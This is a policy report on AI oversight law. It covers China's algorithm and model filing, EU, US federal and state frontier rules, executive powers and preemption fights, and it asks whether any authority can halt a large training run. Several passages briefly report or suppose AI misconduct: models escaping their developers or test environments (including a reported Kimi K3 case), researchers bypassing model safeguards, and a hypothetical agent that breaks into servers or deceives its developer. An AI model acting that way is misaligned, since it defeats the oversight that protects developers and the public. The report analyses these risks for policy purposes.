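Chinese AI companies deal with two kinds of filing, which outsiders often confuse. China introduced the older kind, algorithm filing, in March 2022 for services that recommend content, such as news feeds and video apps. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, quotes the rule as covering services "with public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning that they could sway opinion or get people to act together. Algorithm filing is a notification duty. A provider has to send in its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details within ten working days of starting the service.

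In January 2023 China extended algorithm filing to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law, explains that companies supplying the technology behind these services must also file.

The newer kind of filing came with the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. The wording of the measures changed little. Article 17 requires a generative AI service with the same influence on public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing introduced in 2022. Read literally, the article would let a company launch its chatbot first and file a week later.

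Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator had added a second, much harder procedure to algorithm filing, which remained mostly a formality. In the second procedure, usually called large-model filing, officials test a model before the public can use it. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first" and that lawmaking might follow.

An app that runs on a model somebody else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration. The vendor Tech Jack Solutions gives rough waiting times for all three procedures.

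| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Services that recommend or generate content and could influence opinion | Providers of public generative AI services built on their own or an adapted model | Providers of apps that call a filed model |
| Who reviews it | Provincial and central CAC | Provincial and central CAC, in two rounds | Provincial CAC |
| Estimated wait | 2 to 5 months or more | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

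### The test questions

A company applying for model filing submits a security self-assessment, its agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials can try the model. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try it again, sometimes for several rounds.

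It isn't clear who does the testing. Some people Bit Wise consulted believed that provincial offices ran their own tests, others believed that the offices just forwarded the documents, and some lawyers said that the CAC had hired outside agencies. A press report reposted in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* says that filings go first to the provincial office and that the central office gives final approval. It adds that developers have to show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk.

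A national standard sets out what a provider should check, and its drafters worked from a technical document published in February 2024, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*. The 2024 document sorts the 31 risks into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It asks for at least 2,000 test questions. Evaluators put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless ones, which discourages companies from building a chatbot that refuses everything.

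A 90% pass rate is reasonable for offensive or inaccurate text, because the provider can filter some of the remaining bad answers and users can complain about others. It would be too low for loss of control, because a model that tried to escape its developer in 100 of 1,000 tests could still pass, and there might be no chance to correct the first successful escape. The 2024 document tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test for any of these.

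### Acceptance without refusal

Officials don't formally refuse a model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders don't know how many models have been submitted but have yet to pass. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

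Scholars disagree about whether to call China's filing system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies merely register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan describes something closer to a licence, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The two may partly be describing different procedures, since Sheehan's account fits model filing better and Zhang's fits the lighter procedures.

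Officials can warn a company that ignores the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend its service. They can also have foreign services blocked. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, they can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. These powers can stop a product, but they apply only once a service is offered to the public.

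An applicant's wait seems to depend on its location. Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average wait to two months by guiding applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is shorter than the vendor's estimate of three to six months, and probably shorter than the wait in provinces that handle few models.

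By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed model filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Officials accepted more model filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). In September and October they accepted 133, or about two a day. At that pace, the central office probably can't examine each one in much depth.

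Suppose a Beijing laboratory trains the model from the earlier European example, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between March 1 and May 12, 2027, and files it the next day. It could launch the model in mid-July after a two-month wait, or in mid-November after a six-month wait. With notification, a European official might learn of such a run two weeks before it started but would have no express power to stop it. A Chinese official might first hear of the model through its filing, after training was over, but could then keep it from the public for half a year.

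### What companies don't have to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that uses its best model only to design the next one therefore does not have to file anything. The Chinese rules are clearer on this point than the EU's.

Companies can also choose customers that bring less scrutiny. Bit Wise suggests some may launch abroad while they wait for acceptance at home, or focus on business clients, although officials reportedly take a broad view of which products count as public.

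The rules have no compute threshold. A small phone chatbot has to go through model filing if it could influence opinion, while a research model above Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP does not. The public list is therefore a poor guide to the frontier. It contains well over a thousand services, most of them presumably modest, and the CAC's notice doesn't show how much compute went into any of them.

Many leading Chinese developers release open weights, which anyone can download. The Interim Measures define a provider as somebody who uses generative AI to provide a service, including through an API, so a laboratory that only publishes weights could argue that it provides no service. The regulator might disagree. But even if it prevailed and suspended the laboratory's own chatbot, people around the world could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.

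### Rules about losing control

Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than their filing tests suggest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to the framework, it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to human survival.

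But the framework is guidance, and a company can't be fined for ignoring it. Binding law has changed more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and Merits and Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) describes it as a foundation for governing AI. The law's new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives officials a firmer basis for future rules but places no new duty on companies that train models.

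The rules on human-like services, in force since July 2026, bind companies that offer AI companions and similar products that imitate a person. The safety duties run from deployment through upgrades to the end of the service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), and providers may not pass users' conversations to third parties. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is serious, and a superintelligent system might well exploit it, but a laboratory with no such product can disregard these consumer rules.

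Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 come closer to the subject of halt plans. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. A version of the same Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On September 1 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Chinese models are part of the problem too. In August researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a British government test environment.

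The safety benchmark for large models that Chinese authorities started building in July still targets older concerns such as leaked data and false answers, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies connected with large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to a notice reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, anyone exporting one of them has to register the recipient, destination and intended use beforehand. The Commerce Ministry would ban exports of technology that uses AI to create and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry gave keeping AI under human control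 as one of its reasons.

The ministry would exempt foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app or an API. It also promises nearly automatic permits for technology that companies release as open source, even though that is the one kind of export nobody can reverse. As with American export controls, a company that keeps its technology in the country needs no permission.

The most promising development for supporters of a halt is a planned law. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI over a model's whole life, with safety standards from development to deployment, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Developers would have to disclose safety risks and incidents, and the rules would extend to computing power. If "development" includes large training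 runs, China could require safety measures before a model is finished. But Wang also promised transition periods and room for experiments, and as of early December no published draft appears to require official consent for a training run.

### Campaigns and local offices

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules in bursts, with each campaign aimed at one problem. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to the July issue of Merits and Tree's newsletter. The number of products is more than six times the 2,200 services and apps that officials had accepted by October. The two figures cover different things, and some of the 14,000 products may have broken rules unrelated to filing. Still, the gap suggests that many products reach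 the public before officials examine them closely.

In February, officials cracked down on false AI-made content without labels, as Merits and Tree noted at the time. China's first criminal case against providers of an AI service, which reached an appeal court in January, was about obscenity. These actions concerned content, so they don't show how the regulator would deal with a model that had deceived its developer.

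Filing also depends on provincial offices whose governments want their AI companies to grow. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertises that the city has 30% of the country's filed models. Officials who are proud of that figure have a reason to help applicants pass. A similar conflict of interest arose during the campaign against smog that began in 2013, when local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. The central CAC has the final say over filing, which offers some protection against local leniency, but only for models that reach it.

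### Could China extend filing to training?

On a more optimistic reading, China already has the hardest part of a halt to establish: officials who are used to holding back AI products, companies that are used to waiting, and Communist Party committees inside many of those companies. The government can also move fast. The Interim Measures took effect about five weeks after the government issued them, the regulator added model filing without a new statute, and the October export register applied from the day of its announcement. If China's leaders decided that large training runs threatened the state, they could probably impose a pause faster than a US legislature could hold hearings.

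China faces only a small legal obstacle to requiring an explicit licence for training. Under its Administrative Licensing Law, ministries and agencies can't create a licence through their own rules, which may help explain why the CAC calls its procedure a filing. The licence would need either a law or a regulation from the State Council, the national cabinet, which can issue regulations without a vote in the legislature. The cabinet would also have to find examiners who could judge a training plan, since experience testing models on forbidden questions wouldn't help much.

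The bigger obstacle is that China's leaders don't seem to want a halt. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control, but officials generally treat it as a powerful technology that standards and supervision can manage. When the heads of leading American laboratories called for a slower pace in September, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's version of the Reuters article. Some of that is rhetoric for a foreign audience, but China's policy is also to promote open models, which is hard to combine with a cap on what they can do.

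A fast decision would also be easy to reverse, and other countries might not notice. ControlAI wants a regulator with some independence from politicians, which China's political system is unlikely to provide. And if a government publishes only the filings it accepts, foreigners can't check its refusals. China's nuclear industry suggests another arrangement. Its domestic regulators also answer to the party, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit some plants and check the records themselves.

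## Who could refuse a larger training run today?

As of early December 2026, no authority in the EU, the United States or China clearly has the legal power to stop a domestic company from starting a training run of any size. Several authorities would learn about a large run at some stage, and some could restrict the finished model.

Take a Californian company that sells in Europe, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and earns well over $500 million a year. It plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s:

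5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

If the run starts on March 1, 2027, it ends on July 24. Its compute is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the threshold in the state laws. The regulator ControlAI proposes could refuse to license it, Aguirre's plan would probably require prior approval of a safety plan, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban it.

### Chips, training and internal use

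The company orders its chips from Nvidia for delivery in California. The chips aren't being exported, so BIS receives no licence application and can't object. Local officials could refuse permission for the data centre, but they would be considering noise, water and the power supply, and the company could apply in another county.

The European Commission is the first authority to hear about the run, probably before March. It can ask questions, but it can't make the company wait. No American authority receives an equivalent notice, so officials in Brussels could know about a training run in California that officials in Sacramento and Washington don't know about. California will have the company's published safety framework, and if any of the work happens in New York, that state will have a statement of who owns the company.

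In August the company begins using the finished model to help design the next one. California's Office of Emergency Services might learn of this in the autumn from the company's quarterly summary of internal-use risks, but only if the company had assessed this use as a possible source of catastrophe. The office can't order the company to stop. Because the company intends to sell the finished model in Europe, the Commission could demand documents, test the model and require the company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission would find it harder to defend an order to stop using the model in-house.

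### Release, and the letter to Anthropic

When the company releases the model in October, it sends the Commission a Model Report and publishes a transparency report for California. Neither is an application for approval. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later, but the states can't block it at all.

No US statute requires federal approval for a release either, but in June 2026 a letter from the federal government led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched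 both models off for everybody.

Commerce had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most customers had been without the models for more than two weeks.

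The document was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Using one to control access to an AI model was new, and the legal basis looks weak. Export law lets Commerce treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a chatbot user sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. Commerce's position also conflicts with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing.

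Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory could use the model's replies to distil its own model. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

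A letter like this could also interfere with training, with a stronger legal basis. Engineers who work on a model often handle its weights, and according to the Harvard essay, access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. Commerce could then try to require a licence for every foreign employee working on the Californian company's run. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, so the company might lose some of its best people for months. But the rule doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, who could finish the run without the others. Commerce would also have to find out about the run before it could act.

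People drew very different conclusions from the episode. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, and says the two actions created a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". That seems a fair description of what happened to the releases, although neither company had an application to complete or a published standard to meet.

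According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in a statute. It was already suing the administration over alleged retaliation in a dispute about military uses of its models, which made it easy to suspect the motives behind the order. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that broad shutdown powers invite officials to punish companies they dislike, and that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. Supporters of a halt have reason to agree with part of this, because companies that expect arbitrary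 orders will fight the power to give them, and an administration that can block a model on a whim can also allow a dangerous one.

### After something goes wrong

Suppose that in November 2027 an agent running on the new model breaks into another firm's servers and steals files but hurts nobody. Under the Code, the company must send the Commission a first report within five days if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's own wording may not cover the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a serious incident involving "property" seems to require damage to a physical object, though it says the Commission's guidance offers a way around this. California and New York would be entitled to a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely.

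At this point the Commission could restrict the model or take it off the European market. California's attorney general could ask a court for an order under general state law, as he has with OpenAI, but no court has yet granted one. The company would still have the weights and could keep using them in-house unless an order specifically prevented it.

### The same run in China

A Chinese company that wants to train a model of the same size might buy 150,000 H200s, the number that BIS approved for Tencent. Those chips would finish the run in about 96 days. BIS could have refused the export licence, so the US government is the first that could refuse a Chinese run. Its decision would depend on the buyer and the chips, not on the planned model.

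Once the chips are in place, the company can train the model and use it in-house without filing anything with the Chinese government. The Cyberspace Administration of China learns about the model when the company files it for public use, and can block its release until it passes the tests. If the released product causes an incident, officials can suspend the service.

### The laws against the eight functions

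The table compares existing laws with the eight functions that halt plans require. "Supplied" means that a law performs the function for the companies it covers, even if it covers too few.

| Function | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois laws | US chip export controls | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal trigger | Supplied | Supplied | Partly supplied: for chips, not training | Partly supplied: for public services, not training |
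| 2. Register of models and training runs | Partly supplied: models meant for the EU market | Absent: New York and Illinois register developers | Absent | Partly supplied: public services, after training |
| 3. Register of chips and clusters | Absent | Absent | Partly supplied: reports of some deliveries abroad | Absent |
| 4. Permission before training | Absent | Absent | Partly supplied: some foreign buyers and renters of chips | Absent |
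| 5. Prohibition of superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Inspection and incident warning | Partly supplied | Partly supplied | Absent | Partly supplied: public services |
| 7. Power to stop, with penalties | Partly supplied: market withdrawal and fines | Partly supplied: penalties only | Partly supplied: chip sales and some rentals | Partly supplied: public services |
| 8. Ways to tighten limits and join other states | Partly supplied: the Commission can change the threshold | Partly supplied: New York's office can add reporting rules | Partly supplied: BIS can change its rules quickly | Partly supplied: regulators can add procedures |

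Several partial entries in one row don't add up to a complete function, because different governments hold the parts. The Commission might know that a run is planned and BIS might know where some of the chips went, but neither has a duty to tell the other. The fourth row's only partial entry concerns computing power for foreigners, so it doesn't apply to the run in California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to manage the models' risks and report to the government. It doesn't require them to get permission before training.

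### What could a president do without Congress?

The executive branch has older powers that could fill some of the gap. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed them for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They asked whether the US government could use existing law to track and license AI hardware and the training and release of frontier models. Their short answer was "no", because a system that large would almost certainly need new legislation. But some of the powers they describe could slow the Californian company down.

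The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, is the most promising. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has defined more and more broadly. The survey covers three of its powers that are relevant to a large training run.

The first is the power to demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report how they trained powerful models and protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. Under a similar order, the federal government would learn about the Californian run, but the order wouldn't give anyone the power to refuse the run. Biden's order is also no longer in force, as Lawfare notes.

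The Act's allocation power could stop a training run. The president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, so he could in theory reserve advanced chips for companies that meet safety conditions. He could also order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI calls this reading of the Act unprecedentedly aggressive. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators rather than to stop production. Lawfare adds that Congress designed the Act's strongest powers for steel mills and tank factories, so they fit AI awkwardly.

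Both of these powers may also have expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* says most of the Defense Production Act was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. A bill to extend it for five years would also put new conditions on the allocation power, but it isn't clear that Congress has passed the bill.

The third power may be the most useful for a halt. If the leading companies agreed to stop enlarging their training runs, they would risk being sued as a cartel. Section 708 of the Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The survey mentions agreements to pause larger runs or to set a pace for them. Section 708 is also one of the few sections that don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The companies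 would still have to want to slow down, but the defence removes one of their better reasons for not doing so.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further in some ways. During a national emergency that arises at least largely from abroad, it lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreigners. He might require the Californian company to pass a safety evaluation before selling its model overseas. But the law has an exception for "informational materials", which may cover a model or its answers. The Harvard essay considers the law an even weaker basis than export law for an order like the one to Anthropic. It's also hard to see how the law could reach an American company that trains a model on its own chips with its own money.

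The strangest candidate is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president, in an emergency, close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. Computers emit radio waves, so the section could arguably apply to a data centre. If so, the president would have something close to the shutdown power proposed in halt plans. But LawAI says that nobody has ever used the section and thinks it unlikely to be used for AI. A court might well doubt that Congress meant a law about radio stations to cover AI systems.

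The government can also attach conditions to its money. It could refuse contracts to any developer that starts a large run without an outside safety review, and could bar its other contractors from doing business with that developer. A developer can avoid the first condition by giving up federal work. The second would be harder to withstand, because large developers rent computing power from companies that also sell to the government. LawAI considers this approach novel and aggressive, but thinks it would probably survive in court.

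Finally, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could argue that careless AI development is an unfair business practice. It has used the same theory to make companies improve their data security, mostly through settlements. But those cases tend to follow a failure, and the agency is unlikely to finish building a case before the training run ends.

Lawsuits would be a problem for almost any of these measures. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech. LawAI thinks the government would have a somewhat better case with model weights, because they operate a machine and no human can read them. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that companies could challenge even a new licensing law under the First Amendment or administrative law, and could claim that an approval system denied them due process.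 Congress could address the due process claim by giving applicants clear criteria, a deadline and an appeal, which would be harder for a president improvising with the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### Voluntary checks

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring some frontier models to get government clearance before release, which the president's economic adviser compared to the Food and Drug Administration's product reviews, according to National Law Review. The executive order Trump signed in June instead created a voluntary process through which developers can share models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov reports.

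The Californian company could use this process in October or ignore it. After the letter to Anthropic, which came ten days after the order, it might think it prudent to volunteer. Mayer Brown recounts that one developer has already given the government an early look at its models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. But the process covers models that are nearly ready for public release, so officials would probably see the company's model months after training ended.

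On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Because of the accord, the Californian company's directors may have to answer an uncomfortable question before March 1, but they can still start the run.

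Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

### Bills that would add a power to stop

Some members of Congress want to create that power. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement doesn't mention approval before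 training. Officials could therefore use the emergency authority to stop the Californian run only if it covered unfinished models and they could show that the model was already dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, is more specific. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. At $2 an hour per H100, the Californian run would cost about $690 million, well above that threshold. But an operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model still in training has no revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during structured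 testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

A proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closer to the missing step. On November 30 he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them in-house, and for government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That wait would delay the Californian company's August project until late September at the earliest. Amodei opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

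## Have these laws survived attempts to weaken them?

As of early December 2026, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models and California's frontier law are intact. Several rules that required more of developers did not last. A new president revoked one, a governor vetoed another, and two states rewrote laws before they took effect. Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have also pushed for federal law to preempt, or displace, state law, but they have not yet displaced any of the three state frontier laws.

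### Rules a president can revoke

For less than 15 months, the US federal government required companies to report large training runs. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 applied this rule to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

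This was only a notification duty, but it applied whether or not the company planned to sell the model, and it covered both training runs and the computing clusters used for them, which none of the current laws does. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025 and revoked the order the same day, which he could do without a vote in Congress. No new federal duty to report training runs or clusters has replaced the one in the order.

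The Diffusion Rule, Commerce's worldwide licensing system for chips, also came from the executive branch alone, and the new administration abandoned it too. But executive rules can last if both parties want them. The chip controls on China date from October 2022, and Trump has kept most of them, though he loosened them for the H200. A halt would need that kind of support for much longer. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which would span five US presidential elections.

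### Bills that never took effect

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of California's current law, in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer couldn't have released the model, or used it for most purposes, if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, two years before Illinois's audits begin, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop violations.

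When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't have been his whole objection. The duties changed more. SB 53 lets developers write their own rules and doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said that the final version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

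Similarly, New York dropped the original RAISE bill's ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Both cases suggest that states can pass disclosure laws more easily than limits on what developers do.

Utah complicates this, because its bill was mainly about disclosure and still failed. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". A letter from a Republican White House probably carried more weight in Utah than it would have in California or New York. The White House's opposition doesn't seem to have hurt the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with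 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first state AI law that the federal government challenged in court, though it isn't a frontier law. It covered AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, schooling and health care, and it required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

The Act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 and that the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) explains that the court put enforcement on hold on April 27 only because both sides had asked for it. On May 14, before any judge had decided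 whether the original law was constitutional, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected.

The lawsuit was only partly responsible. The senator who sponsored the original Act and a task force convened by the governor had each already drafted changes, and critics had called the law unworkable for two years.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making an exception for AI that increases diversity or redresses past discrimination. That argument wouldn't transfer easily to a frontier law. SB 53, for example, has no such exception. Two of xAI's arguments would transfer more easily. xAI claimed that the Act's disclosure duties compelled it to speak and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states. A developer could make similar claims about having to publish a safety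 framework, or about New York's rules for a model trained in Texas.

### What the EU delayed

The EU's AI Omnibus also changed duties before they applied. Most of the changes concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in machines. The main duties moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

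The Digital Omnibus amendments to the EU AI Act did not change the duties on systemic-risk models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the rules for general-purpose models. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 51 to 55, which classify systemic-risk models and set out their providers' duties. The Commission's power to fine those providers also took effect on schedule, six days after the Omnibus entered into force.

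In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused. Four months later, after the duties on those models had taken effect, it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect. For AI systems that companies build on their own models, the AI Office can now charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At the maximum rate, a company would owe 3% of its annual turnover after about 219 days, which is the EU's usual maximum for breaches of the model duties.

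The Omnibus weakened a rule already in force, so the guide's claim that nothing in force was rolled back isn't quite right. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, and now they only have to take steps towards that. The Omnibus also lowered the maximum fine for some medium-sized companies to the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is less. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A start-up with no revenue could already face a maximum fine of zero, and this loophole may now be open to larger laboratories too.

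### The campaign for preemption

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can displace state law, and so can an agency acting within powers Congress gave it. The campaign to weaken these laws has therefore moved back and forth between Congress and the executive branch. Most of the chronology below comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

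| Date | Proposal or order | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
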